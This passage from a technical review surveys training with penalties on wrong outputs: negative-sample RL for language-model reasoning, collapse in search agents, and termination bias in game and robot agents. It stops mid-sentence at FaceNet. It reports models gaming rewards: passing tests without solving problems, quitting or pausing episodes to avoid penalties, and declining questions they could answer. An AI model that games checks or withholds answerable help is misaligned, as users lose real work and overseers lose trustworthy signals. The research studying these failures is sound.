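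The failure on puzzles follows from how penalties redistribute probability. If the right answer has a probability of one in a hundred, nearly all the probability that a penalised answer loses goes to other wrong answers. DAPO, like GRPO, compares answers within a group, so a group with no right answer produces no update. At a success rate of one in a hundred, about 85% of groups of 16 would contain no right answer. The rare right answers in the other groups are very useful for training, but NSR discards them.

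Leaked test questions might also explain the good results in mathematics. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the first 80% of a MATH500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 40% of cases, compared with 18% for Llama. But NSR also helped on tasks whose text neither model could complete this way. On KOR-Bench's "operation" tasks, which Llama already did fairly well, NSR raised its score from 60.4 to 67.2. Ordinary training raised it to 76.0, so even on a familiar task without signs of leakage, NSR produced less than half the gain of ordinary training.

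Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that NSR can also fail in mathematics. They trained three models for 300 steps. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, though less than when trained on both kinds of answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned from a stronger model to write long chains of reasoning, got worse. Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled characters.

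Tang and colleagues think the third model failed because repeated penalties moved probability from likely tokens to others, until irrelevant tokens became common. The result resembles the random output that YSS and colleagues saw when they penalised only likely tokens from failed answers. Training only on right answers did not work well for Qwen3-8B-Base either. The model learned to guess the final answer without working through the problem.

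Several differences could explain why Zhu and colleagues had better results. Tang and colleagues used harder problems and no entropy bonus. They also split each batch into 16 parts for successive updates, whereas Zhu and colleagues split theirs into four. Tang and colleagues' model had therefore probably moved further from the version that wrote the answers by the last update on a batch. Neither group varied the number of parts on its own, so its effect is uncertain.

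Tang and colleagues' experiments support the mixed method. Its average score over five reasoning tests was higher than DAPO's on all three models, including the two that NSR alone had failed to improve. For example, it averaged 45.3 to DAPO's 44.1 with Qwen3-8B-Base, and 60.9 to 60.1 with the DeepSeek model.

### Old answers bring back the unbounded loss

Sampling new answers takes a lot of computing time, so developers often reuse old ones. In large systems, some machines may generate answers while others are updating the model. Either way, the answers come from an earlier policy μ, while training changes the current policy π.

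REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this kind, multiplies the gradient of an answer's log-probability by its reward, so on old data it has the same unbounded objective for wrong answers as gradient ascent. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* tested this with Llama 3 8B. The model wrote 16 solutions to each of 7,473 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, and was then trained on these solutions in a single pass without a KL penalty.

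Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of the model's solutions were degenerate and lacked even the required phrase "The answer is". Only about a third of the training answers were wrong, but wrong answers must have outnumbered right ones for some problems, and *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* rules out a stable resting point in that case. A majority of right answers in the whole dataset therefore does not guarantee stability on each problem.

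The paper's remedy, tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR), treats the two kinds of answer differently. Right answers keep their full weight. Each wrong answer receives the weight

min( π(y) / μ(y), 1 )

where π(y) is the answer's probability under the current model and μ(y) its probability under the model that wrote it. When a wrong answer has become a hundred times less likely, its update is a hundred times weaker. This restores the fading that fresh samples provide automatically. The loss used in negative preference optimization (NPO) fades in a similar way, but TOPR measures the change from the model that wrote the answers.

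TOPR's objective provably has a finite upper limit, but only because the weight on wrong answers can fall all the way to zero. If every wrong answer kept even a tiny minimum weight, the objective would be unbounded again.

PPO and GRPO use clipping for a similar purpose. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, show what it does to wrong answers when rewards are binary. The push stops once an answer's probability ratio π/μ falls below 1 − ε, where ε is usually 0.2. No corresponding limit applies if the ratio rises. The strength of the downward push, relative to the gradient of log p, is as follows:

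| π/μ for a wrong answer | REINFORCE on old data | PPO clipping, ε = 0.2 | TOPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The first row matters because a wrong answer can become more likely during training, for instance if it resembles a right one. With clipping, a single such answer can produce a very large update, whereas TOPR caps its weight at one. The table uses one ratio per answer, but language-model versions of PPO and GRPO usually calculate one per token. If every token in a 500-token answer has become 1% less likely, the whole answer is about 150 times less likely. TOPR would give that answer a weight of 0.007, while token-by-token clipping would give each token a weight of 0.99.

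In the GSM8K experiment, clipping kept PPO from collapsing, but PPO stopped improving because most answers soon fell outside the clipping range and no longer affected training. DPO did better, and TOPR reached the highest accuracy. TOPR also beat training on correct answers alone, mainly by reducing the number of problems that the model rarely or never solved.

A further test removed the upper cap from TOPR's weighting, leaving ordinary importance sampling. This worked just as well as TOPR in the standard set-up, but the gradients grew steadily, and only a separate limit on the size of each update restrained them. The researchers then raised that limit a hundredfold and increased the share of wrong answers to 60%. Under these conditions, importance sampling damaged the model, raising its share of invalid solutions from 12% before training to 31% by the end. TOPR still improved the model,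 though less than before.

### How much weight right answers need

TOPR still relies on right answers. The researchers measured how many it needs by changing the baseline, a constant c that training subtracts from every reward. With rewards of +1 and −1, a right answer then counts for 1 − c and a wrong one for 1 + c. If p is the actual share of right answers, their effective share is

p(1 − c) / (1 + (1 − 2p)c)

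For a dataset that is half right and half wrong, a baseline of 0.7 reduces the effective share to 15%. Researchers normally subtract the average reward as a baseline to reduce random variation in the updates, but with old data the baseline also changes what the model learns.

Accuracy on GSM8K was highest when right answers had an effective share of 10% to 20%, whether they made up 10% or 50% of the dataset. The best range was similar on MATH. Accuracy fell when the share approached 1% and fell markedly above 50%.

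When right answers are scarce, training lowers the probability of almost everything in the dataset, including the right answers. TOPR can recover because it gives right answers full weight, however unlikely they have become. A version that also reduced the weight of unlikely right answers did not recover, although its best score was slightly higher than TOPR's when the balance of right and wrong answers was favourable.

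Zhu and colleagues' weight of 0.1 for right answers gives a similar balance. Right answers carry 13% of the total weight if they make up 60% of the samples, and 23% if they make up 75%. Group comparison normally gives right and wrong answers equal total weight. Tang and colleagues got their best validation results by halving the weight of right answers, which reduces their share to about a third.

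All three results support giving most of the weight to wrong answers, although in theory training on reused data with this balance never reaches a stable point. The theory assumes that each example keeps its weight. But in these methods, wrong answers lose influence as the model becomes less likely to produce them, either because they stop appearing in its output or because TOPR reduces their weight.

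The same balance can guide the choice of data. In training over several rounds, the researchers kept only the first right answer to each problem and filled the rest of the dataset with wrong ones. They call this "Anna Karenina sampling", after Tolstoy's line about happy and unhappy families. Llama 3 8B reached 79.6% on GSM8K with this method, compared with 75.4% when answers were chosen at random. The method helped less in the early rounds on MATH, when the model produced so few right answers that each one was valuable.

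### Right answers that become less likely

GRPO samples fresh answers and directly rewards the correct ones, yet it can still make those correct answers less likely. Deng and colleagues call this lazy likelihood displacement, by analogy with the fall in the probability of preferred answers under DPO. They also use the term when the probability of a correct answer rises only negligibly.

To measure the effect, they sampled eight answers to each question and kept the questions that had both right and wrong answers. For each question, they started again from the original model, applied one GRPO update and recorded how the log-probability of the right answers changed. They repeated the test without the penalties on wrong answers. The models were small, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters.

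On many questions, the right answers gained several times as much without the penalties. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model showed an outright fall on a large share of questions under ordinary GRPO. But some of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's right answers gained more with the penalties, and removing them for a whole training run lowered this model's average test performance by 1.3%. The wrong answers evidently contained useful information, even though penalising them held back some right answers.

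In the worst cases, the wrong answers were almost right. One reasoned mostly soundly before a late mistake, and another gave the correct result in the wrong format. GRPO penalises every token in such an answer equally, so it also discourages steps that the right answers share. Deng and colleagues prove that this effect grows when the model represents tokens in right and wrong answers similarly.

GRPO's reward scaling makes this worse on easy problems. If seven of eight answers are right, the single wrong one receives seven times the weight of each right one, and that wrong answer is often nearly right. To counter this, Deng and colleagues reduce the penalty on the tokens in wrong answers that do most to lower the probability of right ones. This improved results on mathematics tests for models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

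Near misses can still be useful in training. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to write convincing solutions with wrong final answers. They used these as the rejected answers in DPO, for models that had already been through reinforcement learning. Of the ways they tried to produce rejected answers, only this one improved the average score of all three models they tested. DPO paired each convincing mistake with a correct answer to the same problem, so the steps the two shared could largely cancel out. Di and colleagues did not test how well such mistakes would work as plain negative rewards.

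### Collapse in search agents

Displacement is more dangerous when a model works in several steps. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies models that answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. The model writes a query, reads the passages it retrieves, and then searches again or answers. Training rewards only the final answer. The loss excludes the retrieved passages because the model did not write them, but they still influence everything the model writes next.

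All four Qwen2.5 models, the base and instruction-tuned versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters, collapsed within 300 steps of GRPO training, and their rewards fell to zero.

The right answers started to lose probability long before the rewards fell. In the run the researchers describe in most detail, the log-probability of the right answers hardly changed at first, while rewards rose. Between about steps 60 and 120 it declined slowly, but rewards kept rising and the gradients looked normal. After step 120 it dropped sharply, the gradients grew rapidly and the rewards began to fall. A developer who watched only the rewards would have seen no problem until shortly before the run failed.

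Deng and colleagues explain the acceleration as a feedback loop. Penalizing wrong answers also makes similar right answers less likely. The model becomes less confident and produces more low-probability answers. Penalizing those answers causes larger updates, which make the right answers even less likely. To check this, they applied single updates to copies of the model from different stages of training. Between steps 120 and 140, one update made right answers less likely for more than half of the questions.

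The loop can begin with the first search query. If a model searches for the right thing but gives a wrong final answer, GRPO penalises the query too. This became common as training went on, and by step 140 about 60% of the wrong answers began with a search that found the same documents as a right answer. The log-probability of the first query fell faster than that of the model's next action, and eventually the model wrote random tokens instead of a query.

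Search results add to the problem because they do not resemble the model's own writing. The more passages the model had in its context, the less probability it assigned to the text it wrote next. Answer length and the share of valid searches hardly changed before the collapse, so longer answers or more frequent searching cannot explain it.

The remedy, called LLDS, adds a penalty when training makes the model's good actions less likely. It applies to every answer that scored at least the average for its group. For each action in the answer, such as a query, LLDS compares the total log-probability of its tokens now with the total when the model wrote it. If the total has fallen, LLDS adds the drops on individual tokens to the loss. Otherwise it adds no penalty, even if a few tokens have become less likely.

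The strength of this penalty decided whether training survived. For the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, GRPO alone collapsed at around step 200. A weight of 0.01 on the penalty delayed the collapse only to about step 220, while a weight of 0.2 prevented it for at least 500 steps. With that weight, none of the four models collapsed. The table gives the average share of exactly correct answers on seven question-answering tests:

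| Model | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 0.312 | 0.360 |
| Qwen2.5-3B instruction-tuned | 0.336 | 0.441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 0.350 | 0.480 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruction-tuned | 0.396 | 0.483 |

The smaller base model tended to search only once. When the researchers relaxed the penalty on its final answers to encourage more searching first, its score rose to 0.440. The GRPO scores come from an earlier paper and are from the best version of each model before it collapsed. Using the best versions favors GRPO in the comparison. The earlier runs also differed in allowing four rounds of searching instead of three.

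These experiments show convincingly that LLDS stabilises training, but they are weaker evidence that displacement is the root cause. Other researchers have blamed the same collapses on small differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model. A penalty that keeps good answers near their earlier probability could also limit the damage from those differences. Whatever the cause, developers can use the early decline in log-probability as a warning while rewards still look good.

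### Checks that can only find mistakes

In mathematics, an automatic check can often confirm that an answer is right, but many checks in other areas can only show that an answer is wrong. For example, a computer program that fails a test has a bug, but one that passes a few tests may still have bugs. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* that training a model only to avoid failures is the natural choice in such cases, because only the failures are reliable.

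On TACO, a set of programming problems, 64.5% of Qwen3-4B's programs that passed the public tests failed a more complete set of tests. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, 73.0% of the model's solutions that passed a simple check of the format and allowed values were wrong. An ordinary reward for passing would train the model to repeat these mistakes. By contrast, every program that failed a public test was wrong.

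Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO) never rewards an answer. It applies the NPO loss to each answer that failed the check and multiplies the result by the share of answers in the same group that passed. If 8 of 16 answers pass, each failure receives half the usual penalty. If none pass, training skips the problem. NOPO uses the passing answers only as evidence that the model has something better to move towards, which avoids penalties that mostly move probability from one wrong answer to another.

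The main experiments trained and tested the models on the same problems. The checks were incomplete during training but complete for the final scores. The results for Qwen3-4B on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, depend strongly on the number of attempts. The mixed method in the table comes from Zhu and colleagues.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|
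| None | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| Both, right answers at 0.1 | 22.4 | 47.6 | 63.6 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

With 512 attempts, the model trained with NOPO solved 40 problems that the original model could not, and failed on only two that the original could solve. But GRPO would be better for a user who wants a single answer, even though it trained on unreliable rewards. NOPO barely improved Pass@1 on this test and slightly lowered it on another programming test, LiveCodeBench. Zhu and colleagues had found large Pass@1 gains in mathematics, so those gains do not carry over to every task.

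The gains with several attempts carried over to new problems. After training on CodeContests, the model's average Pass@16 on three other programming benchmarks was 29.5 with NOPO and 27.7 with the mixed method. With GRPO it was 23.3, slightly below the 23.7 before training. Xu and colleagues also found that NOPO reduced the share of wrong programs among those that passed the public tests, whereas GRPO increased it, apparently by teaching the model to pass the tests without solving the problem.

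The group weighting accounts for a good part of the improvement. With the larger model, Qwen3-8B, the average Pass@16 across five tests was 48.3 with GRPO, 49.4 with the plain NPO loss and 52.1 with NOPO. The method also needs a check that catches most mistakes. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, the model checked its own solutions and flagged only about a tenth of the wrong ones. In that case, NOPO scored 0.9 points more than GRPO with the smaller model and 0.5 points less with the larger.

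NOPO does not remove the risk of collapse. Xu and colleagues trained for at most 150 steps and warn that the entropy of models trained mainly on penalties may grow out of control in longer runs. They monitored entropy and tested the last version saved before entropy diverged. The reported scores therefore depend on stopping in time, as the early gradient-ascent results did, but developers can watch entropy to help decide when to stop.

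## Agents that end the task or do nothing to escape penalties

Penalties can also cause problems without making the model collapse. The model's behaviour stays coherent, but it learns an easy way to avoid penalties, such as ending the task early or doing nothing. Most of the clear cases involve agents, which are systems that act step by step in a game, a simulation or a piece of software. Each attempt at a task is an episode, and training maximises the return, which is the sum of the rewards over the episode.

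### When quitting costs less than finishing

Suppose an agent loses one point per step and gets nothing for reaching its goal. The goal is 20 steps away, and a pit that destroys the agent is 2 steps away. Reaching either one ends the episode. Walking to the goal gives a return of −20 and walking into the pit gives −2, so the best policy is to walk into the pit.

A reward R for reaching the goal reverses the choice if R − 20 is greater than −2, so R must be more than 18. Most training also discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is slightly less than one. The goal reward comes at the end, so discounting reduces it by a larger proportion than it reduces the total penalty. R must then be more than about 19.6 if γ is 0.99, and more than about 51 if γ is 0.9.

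Even a generous goal reward does not settle the matter. The table sets it at 30, adds a time limit of 100 steps and ignores discounting:

| Reward per step | Reach the goal (20 steps) | Enter the pit (2 steps) | Wait for the time limit (100 steps) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −10 | −4 | −200 | pit |
| −1 | 10 | −2 | −100 | goal |
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | goal |
| +1 | 50 | 2 | 100 | wait |

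The rows differ only by a constant added to the reward at every step. A constant c adds 20c to the return for reaching the goal, 2c for the pit and 100c for waiting, so it can change which outcome is best. If every episode lasted exactly 100 steps, the constant would add 100c to every return and their order would stay the same. Adding a constant is harmless in the language-model training described earlier because each answer gets one reward, however long it is.

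*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small tests for learning algorithms, uses this fact to detect hidden bias. In one test, an agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. One version gives a reward of +1 at every step and the other gives −1. An algorithm that is biased towards ending episodes early will do well on the −1 version and badly on the +1 version.

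### Survival and termination bias

Designers can check a step penalty they wrote themselves, but in some methods another model supplies the agent's rewards. Adversarial imitation learning trains a discriminator to estimate the probability D that an action came from an expert rather than the agent. The agent then gets a higher reward for actions that look like the expert's. One common reward is log D, which is always negative, and another is −log(1 − D), which is always positive.

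*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) points out that these methods implicitly give zero reward for everything after an episode ends. The agent therefore gains by ending the episode early if all the other rewards are negative, and by staying in it if they are all positive, even when the expert finished the task quickly.

They illustrate the second problem with a three-state task. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal, while the agent goes back from the second state to the first once before finishing. An ideal discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the step from the first state to the second, D = 2/3 for the step to the goal, and D = 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes. With the positive reward and γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns about 1.78 and the detour about 2.44.

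In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) call this preference for staying "survival bias" and the preference for ending early "termination bias". They consider an agent that loops forever just before the goal, earning a reward on every second step. Looping gives a higher return than finishing when the discount factor γ is above about 0.62, and most training uses a value close to one.

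A reward that is always positive can teach an agent part of a task without any expert demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with one that always gave D = 0.5, so the agent earned the same positive reward at every step. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must keep hopping without falling, this agent scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score. Without seeing any demonstrations, it outperformed an agent trained to copy them directly. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that an imitation method has learned from the expert.

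To remove the bias, Kostrikov and colleagues treat the end of an episode as an absorbing state, which the agent enters and never leaves. Their method, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), learns a reward r_end for this state in the same way as for any other. The return from the last step T is then

R_T = r_T + γ r_end + γ² r_end + … = r_T + γ r_end / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the rewards after the episode ends are together worth 99 times r_end. Adding a constant c to every reward, including r_end, now adds c / (1 − γ) to the return of every policy, no matter when its episode ends. In the pit example, the agent would keep losing a point per step after its destruction, so jumping in would not reduce its losses.

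The correction made a large difference when a simulated robot arm had to learn to reach a block or push one block next to another. With the positive reward and no correction, the agent failed completely, despite 600 human demonstrations. DAC quickly learned both tasks. A mixed reward, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, but Kostrikov and colleagues found it also needs the correction. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy actions, so most rewards are negative and the agent often learns to end the episode.

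DAC marks every ending in the same way, which causes trouble when some endings are failures. Jena and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds. In the first, only reaching the goal ends the episode. In the second, opening any of four doors ends it, but only the red door counts as success. In the third, the agent must open a red door before a blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode. In the fourth, it must reach a goal without touching lava. The table gives success rates:

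| Reward | Goal only | Four doors | Two doors in order | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, learned | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Negative, the same at every step | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Negative, learned | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| DAC | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Mixed, learned | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

An agent given only a constant penalty solved the first task, where the only way to stop the penalties is to reach the goal. With four doors, the same penalty led the agent to open the nearest one, whatever its colour. DAC did no better there, although its low score may be partly due to Jena and colleagues' implementation, which used on-policy training and learned slowly. The mixed reward did best because it rewards the agent for following the expert and penalises it for leaving the expert's route.

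### Crashing, pausing and standing still

The best-known case of termination bias is a game in which a wolf chases sheep. According to *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, a Chinese article translated by the newsletter ChinAI, the wolf earned 10 points for a catch, lost 1 for hitting a rock and lost 0.1 for every second that passed. After early training, it ran into the rock instead of chasing the sheep. If hitting the rock ends the game and a chase lasts 20 seconds, chasing gives a higher expected score only when the wolf has more than about a 10% chance of a catch. The 10-point reward was enough to make chasing worthwhile for a skilled wolf, but not for a beginner that hardly ever caught a sheep.

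A simulated robot arm may also have learned to end episodes early to escape penalties. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained the arm to reach a target beyond two pillars that it could not see. In preliminary runs, touching a pillar ended the episode, and an agent with no reward term for keeping its distance collapsed to a collision rate of 100%. Hao describes this only as a failure to learn. But in the final settings a collision deducts 0.2 points, while the step penalty alone deducts 5 points over a full episode, so an agent that crashed early would have lost few points. When Hao let episodes continue after a collision, agents with the same reward reached the target safely in 92.5% of tests.

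Pausing can serve the same purpose as crashing. Tom Murphy's program for playing Nintendo games identified values in a game's memory that rose while a person played, then searched for button presses that made them rise again. It did not train a policy. In *Tetris* it stacked the pieces badly and completed no lines. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, the program paused and never resumed. It often scored waiting as progress, because counters for the frames and the music kept rising.

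An agent may stand still when moving risks a penalty and waiting does not. *Taming an autonomous surface vehicle for path following and collision avoidance* (2019) anticipates this problem in a self-steering boat. Its first reward would have given the boat zero points for staying in a safe place, so the paper adds a small constant penalty for every step. It also sets the collision penalty at 2,000 points, so a boat that crashes to escape the step penalty incurs a large penalty for the collision.

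On many routes in *CaRL* (2025), a simulated car got stuck in a policy of staying still. Its reward included points for being in the right position and facing the right way, which it could collect without moving. Many runs eventually escaped this policy, but the trained car still slowed down as it approached green lights, apparently to catch the next red one.

Penalties for side effects produce the same inactivity. SafeLife is a grid world in which agents create or remove patterns of living cells and lose points for disturbing other patterns. In the removal task, Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports that small penalties made little difference, but above a strength of about 0.35, the agents largely gave up the task and their side effects fell almost to zero. No setting in between gave both good performance and safety. In the harder creation task, every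 trained agent had a negative overall score, worse than an agent that did nothing.

SafeLife's penalty also covers changes the agent did not cause, which is part of the difficulty. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) found that in levels with random elements, agents incurred large penalties soon after each episode began, and these outweighed the reward for the task. An agent cannot learn which actions to avoid if it is penalised almost whatever it does.

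### Language models that stop answering

For a language model, the equivalent of leaving the game is answering "I don't know". To discourage made-up answers, some developers now give 1 point for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the model has a probability q of being right, answering earns q − λ(1 − q) on average. That is positive when q is above a threshold of λ / (1 + λ), which is 50% for λ = 1 and 80% for λ = 4. An ideal model would answer when q is above this threshold and abstain otherwise.

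Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that training can make a model stop answering questions it could answer correctly. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions on which answering everything would lose points. On 500 held-out questions that the model knew well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When forced to answer these questions, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

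The penalties on the hard questions caused this. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from those questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. On a mixture of hard and easy questions, declining everything earns a higher average reward than answering everything, and the model learned a general tendency to decline before it learned to tell hard questions from easy ones. The average reward rose from below zero towards zero as this happened, so the training curve looked like steady improvement.

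Little in the training then pushed the model back towards answering. As in other training on fresh samples, the reward had less effect as the penalised behaviour became rare. Here that behaviour was answering at all, so the weaker effect also removed the incentive to start answering again. A KL penalty meant to keep the model near its original behaviour weakened by the same factor. Che and colleagues prove that a KL divergence with the two distributions in the opposite order would not weaken in this way.

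One run of a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast and stayed silent for about 6,000 steps, but then recovered. By the end, its median probability of answering was 1.0, although the average was 0.65. These results come from one model family and from question mixtures designed so that answering everything would lose reward overall, so a developer with easier questions might never see the problem.

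The size of the penalty also matters. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) used the same rule on problems that a model got right 70% of the time. When the penalty was 25% higher than the level at which answering everything would break even, answering was worthwhile only above 75% accuracy. The model passed that threshold within 40 steps and continued to answer 94% of the problems. At four times the break-even penalty, it needed 90% accuracy but reached at most 80%. It stopped answering within 80 steps, even on problems it had always solved. The outcome depended on whether the model improved fast enough to make answering worthwhile.

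*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a milder result on a single logic puzzle. With λ = 1, wrong answers fell from 48.4% to 7.8% of attempts and abstentions rose from zero to 70.3%, so right answers must have fallen from about 52% to 22%. The average score improved nonetheless. With λ = 5, the model abstained every time.

Models may also stop early when training has no penalty for errors. In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), an agent that navigates screens learned to end its tasks early because the reward depended mainly on its final turn. Its outputs got much shorter as its reward rose quickly.

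### Making the task worth finishing

A reward for completing the task works if it exceeds the penalties the agent would avoid by quitting, and if the agent succeeds often enough in training to learn about it. The wolf's reward met only the first condition. Extra rewards along the way can help an agent early in training, but they can also reward it for standing still, as they did in *CaRL*. *CaRL*'s replacement reward gives the agent far less guidance and ends the episode after a collision. Ending an episode works as a penalty only when the agent would have earned more by continuing.

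Designers can also correct the value of ending an episode. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) suggests a penalty for ending early or a bonus for every step survived. In the pit example, a penalty of more than 18 for entering the pit would make the goal the better choice even without a goal reward. A survival bonus is riskier, because too large a bonus makes waiting the best policy. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) has the learning algorithm deliberately set a low value for the state after the end. As with DAC's absorbing state, a correction that treats all endings alike still needs another signal to distinguish success from failure.

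Another approach is to avoid negative rewards altogether. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) uses a method that multiplies each reward by 1 − δ, where δ is a chance of termination that rises when a robot violates a safety limit. If the robot earns 1 point for its task and loses 3 for wasting power, its total is −2. A violation that raises δ from 0 to 0.5 changes the total to −1, so the robot gains by being unsafe. To prevent this, the paper rewards low power use instead of penalising high use, and keeps every reward at zero or above.

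For language models, Che and colleagues remove the option of quitting during training. The model must answer every question and state a confidence c between 0 and 1, and it abstains only after deployment, when c is below a chosen threshold. Its training score is

α × (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is essential. Without it, a model that knows its own accuracy scores 0.76 on average when it is right 40% of the time and 0.91 when it is right 10% of the time, so it gains by becoming reliably wrong. Any α above 1 makes better accuracy pay. With α = 2, the share of questions that the smaller model would answer rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

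*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, recommends separating the task from the harm. The agent maximises its task reward, subject to a limit on the expected total harm from its unsafe actions. A designer who combines both into one reward must guess the right penalty before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. With a limit, an algorithm can adjust the penalty during training, raising it while harm is above the limit and lowering it once harm falls below. An agent that does nothing causes no harm, so its penalty shrinks and the task reward counts for more again.

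Without a task reward, an agent can satisfy any limit on harm by doing nothing. If every useful action exceeds the limit, doing nothing is the only permitted policy. Ending the task early can also keep total harm low, so designers who use constraints still need to set the value of each ending correctly.

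## Repulsion without attraction in contrastive and energy-based training

Contrastive training pulls the vectors of matching inputs together and pushes those of unrelated inputs apart. An encoder can do well at either task alone without learning anything useful. For example, it can satisfy the pull by giving every input the same vector. When training only pushes, the result depends first on whether anything limits how far apart the vectors can go.

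### Two points that repel each other

Suppose training maximises the squared distance between two points that start a distance d apart. A gradient step of size η moves each point 2ηd away from the other, so the new distance is d(1 + 4η). Because each step is proportional to the current distance, the distance grows exponentially.

A margin loss stops this by setting a distance that counts as far enough:

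L_margin = max(0, m − d)²

where m is the margin. The push is proportional to m − d, so it fades as the points approach the margin and is zero beyond it. Unlikelihood training fades in a similar way as an unwanted output becomes rare.

Keeping every vector at length one also limits the distance, as described earlier. For two such vectors u and v,

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2u·v

This reaches its maximum of 4, a distance of 2, when the vectors point in opposite directions. The table shows how the distance grows from 1 in each case, with η = 0.1 and m = 1.5:

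| Steps | Squared distance, no limit | Margin loss | Squared distance, unit-length vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 5.38 | 1.46 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 28.9 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.50 | 2.00 |

Maximising the average squared distance between many points does not necessarily spread them out. On the sphere of unit-length vectors, that average is highest whenever the vectors average to zero. An encoder could therefore reach this maximum by sending half of all inputs to one pole and the other half to the opposite pole.

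### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola avoid the two-pole solution with a different measure of spread. They split contrastive training into an alignment loss for the pull and a uniformity loss for the push:

L_align = the average of ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² over matching pairs

L_uniform = log of the average of exp(−t‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²) over pairs of inputs drawn at random

where t is a positive constant, usually 2 in their experiments. The exponential gives most of the weight to pairs that are close together. The two-pole arrangement has a uniformity loss of about −0.69, because half of its pairs coincide. If nearly all pairs are at right angles, as random vectors with many dimensions are, the loss is about −4, which is much better.

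Wang and Isola prove that only a perfectly even spread over the sphere minimises the uniformity loss. They also prove that, as the number of random items grows, the ordinary contrastive loss separates into a pull, which perfect alignment minimises, and a push, which an even spread minimises.

To test how much each part contributes, they trained encoders on STL-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. The encoders saw no class labels. A simple linear classifier then had to recognise the class of each photograph from the encoder's 128-number vector. In these runs the uniformity loss always had a weight of 1:

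| Weight on alignment | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20.5% |
| 0.0025 | 36.3% |
| 0.025 | 57.9% |
| 0.25 | 76.8% |
| 1 | 80.8% |

Training on uniformity alone was stable, but the encoder's accuracy was only about 10 points above random guessing. Doubling the weight on uniformity raised accuracy only to 21.9%. Uniformity pushes apart the vectors for two crops of one photograph as it would those for any two inputs, so they can end up as far apart as the vectors for photographs of a dog and a ship. The encoder can use any detail to spread its vectors, including the tint or position of the crop. Training for alignment makes it ignore such details, and even a very small weight on alignment helped a lot.

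An encoder trained only for alignment can reach a loss of zero by giving every photograph the same vector. This happened in Wang and Isola's experiments when alignment had a much higher weight than uniformity. A classifier given these identical vectors can only guess, which gives an accuracy of 10% with ten equally common classes.

They also took an already trained encoder and continued training it with one loss at a time. The chosen loss improved, but the other loss and the accuracy got worse. When they used both losses, accuracy rose steadily. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of separately trained encoders, because the runs started from the same encoder and differed only in the loss.

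### Hard negatives and collapse to a single point

An encoder can also send every input to one point when training does include a push, if it pushes on the wrong examples. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, described a face-recognition system from Google that turns each photograph into a unit-length vector of 128 numbers. It trains on triplets, each with a photograph a, another photograph p of the same person, and a photograph n of somebody else. The loss is

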